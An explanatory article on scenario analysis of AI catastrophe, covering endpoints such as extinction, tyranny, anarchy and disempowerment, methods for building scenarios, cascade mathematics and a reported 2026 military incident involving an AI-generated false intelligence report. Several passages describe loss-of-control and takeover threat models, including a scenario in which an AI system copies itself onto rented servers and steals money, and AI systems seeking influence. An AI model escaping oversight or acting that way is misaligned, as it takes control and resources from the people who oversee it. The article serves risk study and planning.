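# Scenario analysis of how AI failures could lead to extinction, excessive state control or anarchy

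## What are the three endpoints, and what is scenario analysis for?

Scenario analysis is a planning method in which analysts describe several possible futures and check how a decision would turn out in each. Herman Kahn developed it for the US military at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted it in the early 1970s. Researchers and governments now apply it to AI, including to the worst cases, in which an accident, a crime or a political shock involving AI leads step by step to human extinction, a government that nobody can remove, or the breakdown of public order.

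In an invented example, a criminal group uses an AI system to find flaws in the software that controls a regional power grid, and shuts the grid down one January night. In the mildest outcome, engineers cut off the damaged control system, restart the power stations by hand and restore heat to most homes within three days. Some people die, but the utility replaces its software and the country recovers.

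Other continuations are worse. The government might declare an emergency, use an AI system to watch all private communications for further attacks, and postpone an election. The emergency continues after the attacks stop, and ten years later no court or parliament can end it. Or the attack might wreck large transformers that take many months to replace. Water pumps and card payments fail, unpaid police officers go home, the trouble crosses borders, and eventually nobody can enforce rules anywhere in a wide region. Extinction is the hardest outcome to reach from here, because a blackout leaves most people alive. It would take a second disaster. Perhaps a nuclear-armed government mistakes the attack for the start of a war, and the war is fought with weapons that kill people even in places that never depended on the grid.

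The attack is the *initiating event* in all four stories, meaning the first failure, misuse or shock in a chain. The stories differ mostly in the state of their *barriers*, which are things that can stop a chain from reaching its next step, such as spare transformers or a law that ends emergency powers after thirty days. A *cascade* is a process in which the failure of one system causes failures in others that depend on it, as when a power failure stops the pumps. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an extreme form, in which a modest shock to fragile, interdependent systems grows through feedback into an irreversible collapse. An *endpoint* is the large-scale, long-lasting outcome at which a chain stops.

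A *scenario* is a description of one possible future, used to test decisions. A *forecast* states what will happen, or how likely it is. People easily mistake a scenario for a forecast because a detailed story feels probable. If a scenario has five steps, each 70 percent likely once the step before it has happened, the whole sequence has a probability of only about 17 percent (0.7⁵).

Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI strategy, supplies several other terms. A *threat model* describes an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, whether or not it kills everyone) and the path leading to it. A *theory of victory* describes how people could avert one. A *strategic parameter* is an uncertain feature of the world, such as the speed of AI progress, that affects which plan would work. Analysts generate scenarios by setting several parameters to particular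 values. They can also run a *tabletop exercise*, in which participants play governments, companies or other actors and decide what to do as events unfold. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of these exercises at RAND, in which players facing a "robot insurgency" prioritized tougher infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

### Why planners compare several futures

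Insurers can price house fires because many houses have burned, but there is no similar record for the arrival of very capable AI. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that pinning down a one-percent chance might take a thousand trials with ten bad results, whereas an existential catastrophe allows no second trial. Expert judgement has not made up for the missing data. Convergence Analysis points to a 2019 tournament on AI progress at the forecasting site Metaculus, where by one analysis the predictions only narrowly beat chance. A more favourable analysis of other AI questions still found them harder to forecast than most. In a later tournament on existential risks, specialists and forecasters with strong track records debated for months, and their estimates of AI extinction risk stayed far apart. A planner who picks one of those estimates and prepares only for the future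 it implies is relying heavily on weak evidence. Comparing several futures at least shows which plans would fail badly if that estimate is wrong.

Governments have accepted this reasoning. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five futures for officials to test policies against, and leaves estimates of their likelihood out of scope. It distinguishes risk from "deep uncertainty", in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data will not resolve it. The scenarios assume no intervention by the UK government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, also assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios, which range from a plateau to systems that broadly surpass people. Its evidence stops in October 2025,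 and AI has since advanced beyond the plateau scenario, which shows that scenarios can go out of date even when they are not presented as predictions.

The philosopher Adam Bales compares scenario analysis of catastrophes to risk modelling at NASA. Engineers planning a space mission can study a part's failure if it is plausible enough to deserve attention, without first proving that the part will fail.

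That is a fair defence, but probabilities still matter. Planners could ignore them if one plan worked in every scenario, but most plans do well in some scenarios and badly in others. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay that sorts bad AI outcomes into families, gives such trade-offs as a main reason for considering the outcomes together. Restricting access to powerful AI, for example, may reduce misuse while concentrating power in a few hands, so somebody has to judge which danger is greater. Convergence Analysis concedes that probabilities matter, and recommends scenarios partly as a way to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

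### The endpoints and two published lists

*Extinction* means that no living human remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. *Excessive state control* is rule by a government that its people can no longer check, correct or replace. *Anarchy* is the absence of any authority able to enforce rules and keep basic order. In political philosophy the word can also mean voluntary cooperation without a state, but that is not the meaning here.

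Scholars of existential risk divide the outcomes differently. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classifies catastrophes by the kind of future in which humanity gets stuck. That future may be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". All three involve *lock-in*, a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer reverse. Speaking to Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with survivors reduced forever to foraging in a ruined environment, and dystopia with a totalitarian regime that has enslaved the whole world.

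*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) keeps extinction and collapse but replaces dystopia with permanent human disempowerment. It defines irreversible civilizational collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity needed for a viable human future. Recovery would not require rebuilding today's institutions or technology. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilization is going and any realistic means of regaining it, though people may remain numerous and prosperous.

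| Outcome | In Ord's list | In Sienicki and Sienicki's list |
|---|---|---|
| No humans remain | Extinction | Human extinction |
| A government that its people cannot check or replace | Unrecoverable dystopia, if it is worldwide, terrible and permanent | Permanent disempowerment, if rule by a few people counts as humanity losing its influence |
| No authority able to keep order | Unrecoverable collapse, if civilization goes too and never returns | Irreversible collapse, on much the same condition |
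| AI systems rule and people live comfortably | Unrecoverable dystopia, if such a future has little value | Permanent disempowerment, if there is no way back |

Excessive state control can exist in one country while its neighbours stay free, but under the conditions in the table, neither published list would count that case. Anarchy and collapse can also occur separately. Ord's foragers have lost civilization, yet a foraging band can keep order among its members. A modern city whose police have vanished lacks order but still has its engineers and libraries.

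Rule by AI fits the three endpoints worst. If AI systems make every important decision and people cannot overrule them, there may be no human government exercising excessive control, but there is no anarchy either, because rules are still enforced. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* lists AI disempowering humans separately from a few people seizing power, and rejects both even where everyone is materially well off. The simplest fix is to treat *disempowerment*, humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its future, as a fourth outcome that can overlap with the other three. For example, the rule of a dictator who relies on AI for every judgement might begin as excessive state control and gradually become disempowerment without anyone noticing when.

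Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency by a number between 0 and 1, and acknowledge that it leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Their category is therefore also unclear about whether humanity has lost its influence under a worldwide dictatorship, where one person has enormous influence and billions have none. The answer depends on whose agency the analyst counts, which is a question of values that measurement can't settle.

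People disagree even about whether human extinction would always be an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that replacing humans with other beings, including artificial ones, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are intelligent and can have lives that go well. Sienicki and Sienicki class biological extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects, and accept that an analyst who counts successors would have to revise this. Many readers will feel that the death of everyone they know is a catastrophe whatever comes next. Greaves's argument is compatible with that feeling, since it concerns the value of the long future and sets aside any special concern for humans.

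Some lists mix outcomes with the routes to them. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, sorts disasters caused by human decisions into war, totalitarianism and decay, which is structural failure with no single decisive event. These categories are close to the three endpoints, but war is a route that can end in extinction, conquest by a tyrant or a peace treaty. The "hot mess" in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is also a route, in which many small harms add up and no one cause stands out. The essay's guess is that a bad transition to advanced AI would most likely take this form, but that gives little indication of where the transition would end.

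### Severe and permanent are different things

The severity of a catastrophe doesn't determine how long it lasts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies incidents in which people lose control of AI by both severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It calls mild and easily contained events "deviation", great but containable damage "bounded" loss of control, and maximally severe and permanent harm, such as extinction, "strict" loss of control. The paper plots twelve scenarios from the literature on these two axes, but it uses economic impact as a proxy for both, which limits how well the plot can separate them. It also leaves out disempowerment as too uncertain, although disempowerment is the case that would combine low visible damage with high permanence.

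Sienicki and Sienicki put the distinction into probabilities. Let p be the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three of their endpoints once that catastrophe has happened. Then

chance of an existential outcome = p × (1 − Q) + chance of reaching an endpoint without any such catastrophe.

The last term can make up most of the total. With made-up values of 10 percent for p and 95 percent for Q, the catastrophe route contributes 0.5 percent. Adding a 2 percent chance that people gradually hand over authority and can never take it back brings the total to 2.5 percent, four-fifths of which comes from a route with no disaster in it. Preparing for blackouts and pandemics would not reduce that part.

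They also warn against multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each endpoint. Suppose each chance is 90 percent. Multiplying gives about a 73 percent chance of avoiding all three, which is right only if the endpoints are independent. They seldom would be, since a ruined society is likely to be worse at resisting both tyrants and disease. The chance of avoiding all three would be 90 percent if the endpoints always occurred together, and 70 percent if no two could occur together.

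Permanence is also much harder to observe than severity. Greaves notes that after a worldwide totalitarian takeover, people could call the regime permanent but could not know that it was, because it might still prove short-lived. Even a society that has failed to recover after a century may recover in the next one. Extinction is the only exception, because it is permanent by definition, at least for the species.

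Unlike extinction, the other two endpoints therefore need an argument that they would be permanent. Tyrannies and periods of disorder have usually ended. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies after twelve years, and the Soviet Union collapsed largely from within after about seventy. An analyst who calls a future tyranny permanent has to explain what would prevent both conquest and internal collapse. A world government would face no foreign armies. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* suggests that AI might weaken internal resistance by doing the work of officials who might otherwise have leaked, blown the whistle or resigned. Martin adds that surveillance introduced as a temporary defence against dangerous AI could become permanent, but rates stable worldwide totalitarianism as low in plausibility. Martin acknowledges that the ratings rest on intuition.

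The case is weaker still for anarchy. When authority disappears, neighbours, militias or new governments tend to move in, and some of them stay. Martin finds decay highly plausible but sees no obvious path from it to an existential catastrophe, except through the spread of weapons so destructive and so easy to obtain that small groups could keep bringing down whatever order people managed to rebuild. Without such a mechanism, anarchy is an endpoint only in the modest sense of a large and long-lasting outcome. That would be bad for the people who live out their lives in it, but it would not end humanity's prospects.

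## How do analysts reduce millions of possible futures to a few scenarios?

Analysts usually start by listing the strategic parameters that matter for their question. These can be quantities, such as the number of years until AI matches people at most mental work, or categories, such as whether a company or a government gets there first. No list suits every purpose, and as Convergence Analysis points out, one planner may be able to change a parameter that another has to accept. A small start-up has to accept international safety standards, while a large government can help write them.

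Each scenario takes one value for every parameter, so adding a parameter multiplies the number of possible scenarios. Ten yes-or-no parameters give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. The methods below differ mainly in how analysts avoid examining every combination.

### One or two parameters

The simplest method varies a single parameter. The economist Anton Korinek considered three arrival times for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board: roughly five years, roughly twenty years, and a "business as usual" case. The AI company Anthropic, which develops techniques for making AI safer and ways of measuring how safe it is, instead varied how hard it is to make AI safe. If safety is easy, the techniques work and the measurements confirm it. If safety is moderately hard, both are needed to avoid catastrophe. If it is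 close to impossible, the techniques fail, but the measurements could still help convince other people of the danger. Measurement is therefore useful in all three cases, which is what planners hope to find. Because this method holds everything else fixed, Anthropic's three cases can't show what would change if a hostile government led the field.

Planners can combine two parameters in a grid. They often take two extremes of each, which gives four scenarios. Convergence Analysis combines Korinek's three values with Anthropic's three to get nine, and uses them to show why parameters need to be considered together. On timing alone, AGI in twenty years looks better than AGI in five, because it leaves more time for safety work. But if safety turned out to be easy, the earlier date might be better, since people would get the benefits sooner. A grid can show this kind of interaction, but only between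 the two parameters the analyst chose.

Convergence Analysis estimates that analysts can reason through every combination by hand for at most about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield (2022) reached that limit in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios*, which examines whether European regulators could still enforce competition law as AI advanced. The longer version of their study has four parameters with three values each and a fifth with six, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, so they assessed each parameter separately.

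Hua and Belfield expect fast progress to weaken enforcement, because a fine may arrive years after competitors have left the market. They expect enforcement to be easier if computing power is the scarce ingredient, since regulators can measure and divide it more easily than talent or data. A single dominant developer also makes market power easier to prove, but very capable AI could help a company hide its conduct. A regulator might easily deal with a dominant company that has ordinary AI but be helpless against one whose AI is far better than the regulator's. Judging dominance and capability separately, with all else equal, therefore doesn't show what happens when they occur together.

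### Striking out inconsistent pairs

*Morphological analysis* considers all the parameters together. The analyst lists the parameters and their possible values, then checks every pair of values from different parameters. The analyst discards any combination containing a pair that could not plausibly occur together, and groups the rest. Checking pairs is practical because there are far fewer of them than full combinations. For example, ten parameters with three values each give 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs.

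Here is an invented example with three parameters. AI progress may be slow, steady or sudden. The best systems may belong to one developer, to several rivals, or to anyone who downloads them. There may be no rules, national laws only, or a binding treaty with inspections. That gives 27 combinations, and four judgements reduce them to 17.

| Pair struck out | Reason | Combinations removed | Left |
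|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden progress, anyone can download the best systems | Public copies would lag behind a jump that took only weeks | 3 | 24 |
| Sudden progress, treaty | Negotiations take years | 2 | 22 |
| Anyone can download the best systems, treaty | Inspectors could not find every private copy | 2 | 20 |
| Slow progress, one developer | Rivals would have time to catch up | 3 | 17 |

Each pair appears in three combinations, one for each value of the remaining parameter. Two rows remove only two combinations because an earlier row already removed the third.

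The analyst can then sort the 17 by similarity into four groups, each of which can become one scenario. Six are races between several rivals with no treaty, four have a single front-runner and no treaty, four have freely available systems, and three have a treaty.

None of the four judgements is certain. Governments might sign a treaty before a sudden jump, for instance, which would contradict the second row. The last row is even more doubtful, because a government that controlled the supply of advanced chips might keep its monopoly through decades of slow progress. Ruling out that pair removes a future that anyone studying excessive state control would want to examine, and readers who see only the finished stories won't know it was removed.

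The UK Government Office for Science used a version of this method for the first edition of its scenarios, with the help of more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Checking them for consistency left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but it doesn't show which future is most likely. The 2026 edition separates job losses from the spread of AI, because peer reviewers wanted to avoid confusing the two. The Office acknowledges that its scenarios still generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used. As a result, it gives little attention to futures in which few people can use very capable AI because of the law, restricted access or public distrust.

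### Clustering the opinions of experts

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 parameters, ranging from the speed of progress to the region where advanced AI first appears. Four of them have four possible values and the other ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. Spending one minute on each would take nearly 29 years of continuous work. The paper counts 47 values, but its appendix lists 46, and the total follows from the 46.

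The team asked people to score each value for its likelihood and its impact on society and security. It approached AI companies, universities, and risk analysts, including some in defence and intelligence, and recruited through online forums and conferences on existential risk. It received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, perhaps because the impact questions required more speculation. Respondents also rated their own expertise, which ranged from basic knowledge to active work in the field.

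Respondents gave the highest impact score, 88 out of 100, to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. An arms race between countries scored 86, and AI systems that seek influence scored 84. Respondents considered the fast takeoff fairly unlikely, giving it 45 for likelihood, compared with 67 for the arms race and 65 for influence-seeking. They thought it most likely, at 78, that the US or Europe would develop advanced AI first. The next most likely possibilities, at 74 each, were that the problem of giving AI the right goals would remain unsolved and that failures of AI systems, rather than misuse or gradual social change, would be the main danger.

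To get from scores to scenarios, the team paired the values and averaged their scores. AGI had a likelihood score of 51 and a competitive takeoff (a rapid advance that governments and companies expect and pursue) had 55, so the pair received 53. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, Kilian and colleagues had 1,120 left. They sorted these with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts data points with similar numbers into the same group, and wrote a story for each of four groups:

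- In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward, AI stays weak, and advanced systems arrive only after about 2062. Cyberattacks are the main danger.
- In *Accelerating Change*, a few giant companies gain power at the expense of governments, and technology changes faster than institutions can manage.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks* has no single powerful machine. Many modest AI systems interact across networks and become hard to control together.
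- *Emergence* is the least likely of the four and the most damaging. A secretive programme in Asia achieves a fast takeoff before 2042, during an arms race.

The algorithm contributed less to this reduction than it seems. The user of k-means sets the number of groups, so the team chose to have four. The scores are also not probabilities, because the three possible periods for the first arrival of advanced AI scored 42, 66 and 43, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100 percent. Nor does averaging scores show how likely a combination is. If 51 and 55 were the percentage chances of two independent developments, the chance of getting both would be about 28 percent, well below their average of 53. Similar scores are weak evidence that two values belong in the same future, because respondents judged each value by itself and were not asked directly whether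 any two could coexist. The team did separately check which scores tended to rise and fall together.

Any errors in the experts' judgments also carry over into the clusters. Convergence Analysis's main reservation is that the four scenarios may describe expert opinion accurately and still be poor guides to the future. The paper itself cites the bad record of past AI predictions. It found that people with more expertise gave answers that varied less than beginners' did, but people who have read the same arguments can agree and still be wrong.

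Four years later, some of the answers already look poor. Respondents favoured an arrival 20 to 40 years away, and two of the four scenarios use that timing. *Balancing Act* assumes AI that barely improves on the systems of 2022. But according to the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Although respondents gave such weak AI a likelihood of only 27, the clustering still made it a full scenario. This is reasonable for testing plans, but it is a reason not to treat the four scenarios as equally likely.

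### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, relied on discussion, whereas Kilian's team used an algorithm. *Advanced AI*, which they published in July 2025, presents five scenarios, each with two endings.

In *Plateau*, a shortage of good data and money stalls progress. In *Big AI*, a few American companies end up controlling very useful systems. In *Diplomacy*, an AI system copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it, and the scare leads the US and China to negotiate. *Arms Race* ends either in war or in a long standoff between rival powers. In *Take-off*, AI rapidly improves itself, and in one ending people lose control of it.

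The two endings usually share a history up to some decisive event. *Plateau* splits in 2027, when a leading company gambles on a huge training run. If the run disappoints, investors flee and AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool. If it succeeds, a competitor soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The second ending is closer to anarchy, but governments respond with new laws and stronger cyber defences, and order survives.

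The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters and kept nine. It dropped parameters that mattered mainly as causes of others, such as a public backlash, and those that were mainly results, such as job losses. This avoids counting the same uncertainty twice, although an analyst interested in how public order breaks down might have kept both. Each of the nine was a yes-or-no question, defined precisely enough to check. For example, a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors.

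Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre lists four kinds of combination it discarded, including those with an arms race but no AI that can greatly speed up AI research, since governments would then have less to race for. Applying the four exclusions strictly leaves 210 combinations, which is still far too many to write up. The staff therefore discussed which differences mattered to policymakers and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives.

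The Centre also excluded some futures for reasons other than consistency. It left out those in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, which it says are plausible but less relevant to policy. That choice may suit an exercise meant to prepare governments for trouble, but it means the finished set is not evidence that powerful open models always lead to disaster. The published coding of this rule also contains an error. By the Centre's own definitions, it discards the futures with misuse and keeps the ones without, so anyone who reran the filter from the published codes would get the wrong set.

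Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, then commented on drafts. The first version of *Arms Race* assumed that rivalry would end in acute conflict, and the Centre added the long standoff only after reviewers argued that countries might act more cautiously. The Centre decided against assigning likelihoods, so it has no way to show that a scenario has become less likely. In *Plateau*, for example, progress stalls by late 2026, which has not happened.

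### Diagrams of causes

A combination of parameter values describes a state of the world but doesn't explain how one thing leads to another, which a diagram can show. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022) maps the disputed questions about catastrophic AI risk, based on a literature review and conversations with experts. It extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Convergence Analysis counts 26 main parameters in the MTAIR map, each containing a smaller diagram. Arrows run from questions such as how suddenly AI will improve, through the prospects of various kinds of safety research, to several ways of losing control of AI.

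Because the catastrophes are in the diagram, an analyst can represent an intervention by changing one box, or *node*, and following the effects. An invented example has three nodes. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that developers are racing each other. They test their systems thoroughly 30 percent of the time if they are racing and 80 percent of the time if they are not. Serious loss of control has a 2 percent chance after thorough testing and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Then

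chance of thorough testing = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5

chance of losing control = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

An agreement that cut the chance of a race to 20 percent would lower the final figure to 4.4 percent. A law that raised the chance of thorough testing to 90 percent, with or without a race, would lower it to 2.8 percent. Analysts could not compare the two policies this directly using a list of scenarios. Anyone who disagrees with a number can also change it and see whether the ranking changes.

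The calculation is only valid if the arrows stand for causes. In the model by Clarke and colleagues, an arrow means that learning about one node should change the estimate for another, which is also true of things that merely occur together. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but holding its needle in place won't prevent the storm. Before using such a map to test a policy, an analyst has to check that each arrow on the route would still hold if someone deliberately changed the node it starts from.

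The diagram's arrows also never form a loop. This keeps the arithmetic manageable, but it means the diagram cannot directly show how a race speeds up AI progress and how faster progress can then intensify the race. Convergence Analysis calls the approach fragile because it takes a great deal of work before it produces anything, and because a simple chain of influences is unlikely to capture such a complex and unprecedented situation. It adds that safety engineers have been moving from simple cause and effect towards studying whole systems.

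Pathway modeling is a more modest approach. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) contains a flowchart for each of six risks, from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for designing organisms. A malicious person uses the tool to design a disease, then produces and releases the disease, and many people fall ill. Protective measures can act early in the pathway, by limiting what the tool can do, or later, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe.

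The best place to intervene varies with the risk. For a sudden loss of control to a superintelligent AI, Chin puts most measures upstream, while developers could still stop, because little would help later. When AI gradually displaces workers until many cannot afford basic needs, the hazard is capable AI itself, which people want, so most of the protection has to come downstream, in how societies adopt AI and provide for those who lose their income.

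The flowcharts are easy to follow and to criticize, since a reader can object to a single step. But Chin gives only one scenario for each risk, so blocking that path may leave many others open. Chin also gives no probabilities, and the chart for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Separate charts make it harder to show how disasters combine. In Chin's example, an authoritarian government in an AI race uses AI to launch a cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. That sequence begins in one flowchart and continues in another.

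## How can one AI failure spread into a catastrophe?

Sienicki and Sienicki describe four stages in the spread of a failure: an initiating event, propagation, feedback and loss of coordination. In a hypothetical example, a large bank's AI fraud detection system blocks millions of legitimate payments after a faulty update.

That is the initiating event. Its consequences depend mostly on what relies on the affected system. A faulty update to a system that recommends films would do little more than annoy people. *Propagation* begins when other systems fail because they no longer get what they need. In this case, shops can't take cards and truck drivers can't buy fuel, so supermarkets miss their deliveries.

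*Feedback* occurs when later failures affect earlier ones. Worried customers rush to withdraw cash, the fraud system treats the rush as suspicious and blocks more accounts, and this worries more customers. The strength of such effects matters a great deal. Suppose each failed business brings down r others on average. As long as r is below 1, the total number of failures from a single first one is

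1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

With r = 0.5 the total is two businesses, and with r = 0.9 it is ten. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the failures can continue until few businesses are left. But feedback can also calm a crisis. If the central bank promises to cover every deposit, fewer people rush to withdraw their money and r falls.

In the last stage, people lose the ability to organize a response. The bank's engineers know how to reverse the update, and the country still has food, fuel and trucks. But the bank and the government issue conflicting instructions, forged announcements circulate, and nobody can get the fuel to the trucks. Sienicki and Sienicki emphasize that a society can keep its equipment and expertise but be unable to use them. They add that local coordination may continue after national coordination breaks down.

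Failures don't have to go through all four stages in order, and they can spread to several sectors at once. Most would stop early. The one in this example would stop if somebody reversed the update on Friday evening.

Stix and colleagues therefore advise that, before deploying AI, organizations study how a failure could spread through connected systems, partly by having testers attack the system. Their mildest category of lost control, "deviation", covers incidents that cost less than the threshold the US government uses for national-level events. The bank's faulty update could fall on either side of that threshold, depending on how many other systems relied on the bank.

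### A chain that stopped before a boarding

A real failure in 2026 appears to have passed through the first two stages. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated it with a large language model, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an Intercept article that draws on CNN's account.

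The failure began with a false report and spread because people who had not written the report relied on it. The military planned to intercept and board the ship. Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation, according to Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (2026). The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender write, in a Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), that the plan included aircraft and soldiers and that officials rechecked the report only moments before the operation was due to begin.

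A check on where the information came from therefore stopped the error, but only after several earlier chances to check had passed. People were in charge throughout, yet the error still got as far as an operational plan.

Feedback had not yet begun, because China had nothing to respond to. After a boarding, China might have sent warships to protect its other vessels, and American analysts might have taken the warships as proof that the cargo was valuable. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could speed up this kind of escalation and give leaders more information than they can absorb in a crisis.

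It is hard to say how close the two countries came to war. Biddle writes that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". Extinction would have required a boarding, a violent response, a failure of diplomacy, a nuclear war, and the deaths of all its survivors. A boarding could instead have ended in an angry protest and an apology. The evidence for the incident itself is limited. CNN relied on four sources, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), and Gebru and Bender noted on 1 October that other major outlets had not verified the story.

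### Cascades, common causes and slow accumulation

Several systems that share a fault can fail at about the same time without affecting one another. This is called a *common cause* failure, and it differs from a cascade, in which each failure helps to cause the next.

Suppose ten hospitals in ten countries use AI tools to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and each tool fails on one day in a hundred. If the tools fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten hospitals run the same model and a flaw in that model causes the failures, the chance is one in a hundred.

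Using different AI models would help these hospitals, but cutting the connections between them would not, because the fault does not travel from one to another. In a cascade that starts in the power grid, however, a hospital with its own generator is safer, whichever AI model it uses.

Failures with a common cause are a particular concern with AI because many organizations build on the same few models. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) points out that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still do more harm if it underpins systems so interconnected that one failure brings down the whole. For example, a flawed dispatch model may make the same mistake in every city that uses it, rather than only in the city where one tired dispatcher works. Safeguards can also share a weakness, as when five emergency services rely on one phone network and may all lose communication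 if it fails.

Real incidents often combine the two patterns. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread from computer to computer, as in a cascade, but only because so many machines had the same unpatched flaw in Windows. Bales cites an official estimate that the attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

In slow accumulation, harm builds up over years, possibly without any visible failure. A hospital might employ fewer triage nurses each year because its AI tool works well, until nobody on the staff can do triage without it. Patients may notice no difference during those years, but a fault that would once have caused a few hours of delays can now close the emergency department.

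### The mathematics of coupled networks

In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published a well-known mathematical model of cascades in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. One motivation was the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which power stations shut down, parts of the communication network lost power, and more power stations then failed.

The model has two networks, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer. Random links connect the *nodes* (the stations or computers) within each network, and the average number of links per node, k, is called the mean degree. A node works only if its partner works and the node is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

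Now destroy some stations at random and let p be the share that is left. The partners of the destroyed stations fail too. Their loss cuts other computers off from the main cluster, so those computers fail and bring down their own stations. Failures pass back and forth until no more nodes are cut off. The share P of nodes still working at the end solves

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

A node has on average kP links to working nodes, so in a random network the chance that it has none is exp(−kP), and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − exp(−kP). The formula squares this last term because the node needs such a link in both networks, and multiplies the result by p, the probability that the node escaped the first shock. For a single network the formula is the same without the square.

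The square makes a large difference. The table gives solutions for k = 4.

| Share left after the first shock | Still working at the end, single network | Still working at the end, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when p reaches 0.25. The coupled pair still has 31 percent of its nodes working just above a threshold of about p = 0.61, but collapses suddenly below it. Substituting x = kP into the formula and rearranging gives kp = x / (1 − exp(−x))². The right-hand side has a minimum of about 2.455, near x = 1.26. If kp is below that minimum, no positive P solves the equation and the main cluster disappears. With k = 4, the threshold is 2.455 / 4, or about 0.61.

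Testing two networks separately can make them look much safer than they are together. Damage that would leave a single network with more than half its nodes working can destroy a coupled pair. A single network in which a few nodes have very many links tends to withstand random damage well, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that the same unevenness makes coupled networks more fragile.

The model leaves out most of what protects a real society, such as spare parts, backup generators and repair crews, and it assumes that every node depends completely on its partner. In a follow-up paper that same year, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. The model also counts any node outside the main cluster as failed, although a town with its own power station could keep its lights on. Zero percent therefore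 means that no large connected network remains. It does not directly measure how many people die or whether anyone keeps order. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that applying the result to real infrastructure requires evidence about actual dependencies and safeguards, and that the model by itself does not establish a path to extinction.

AI could make the model's assumptions more realistic. If grid operators come to rely on AI to balance supply and demand, and the AI runs in data centres powered by the grid, each network depends on the other. The danger depends on whether operators can still run the grid by hand and how long the data centres' backup generators last.

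### Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm"

The same equation shows how slow damage can leave networks vulnerable to sudden collapse. If an intact pair of networks loses 5 percent of its nodes, the share still working falls from 96 to 90 percent. But if earlier damage has already reduced p to 65 percent, losing another five percentage points reduces the share still working from 46 percent to zero.

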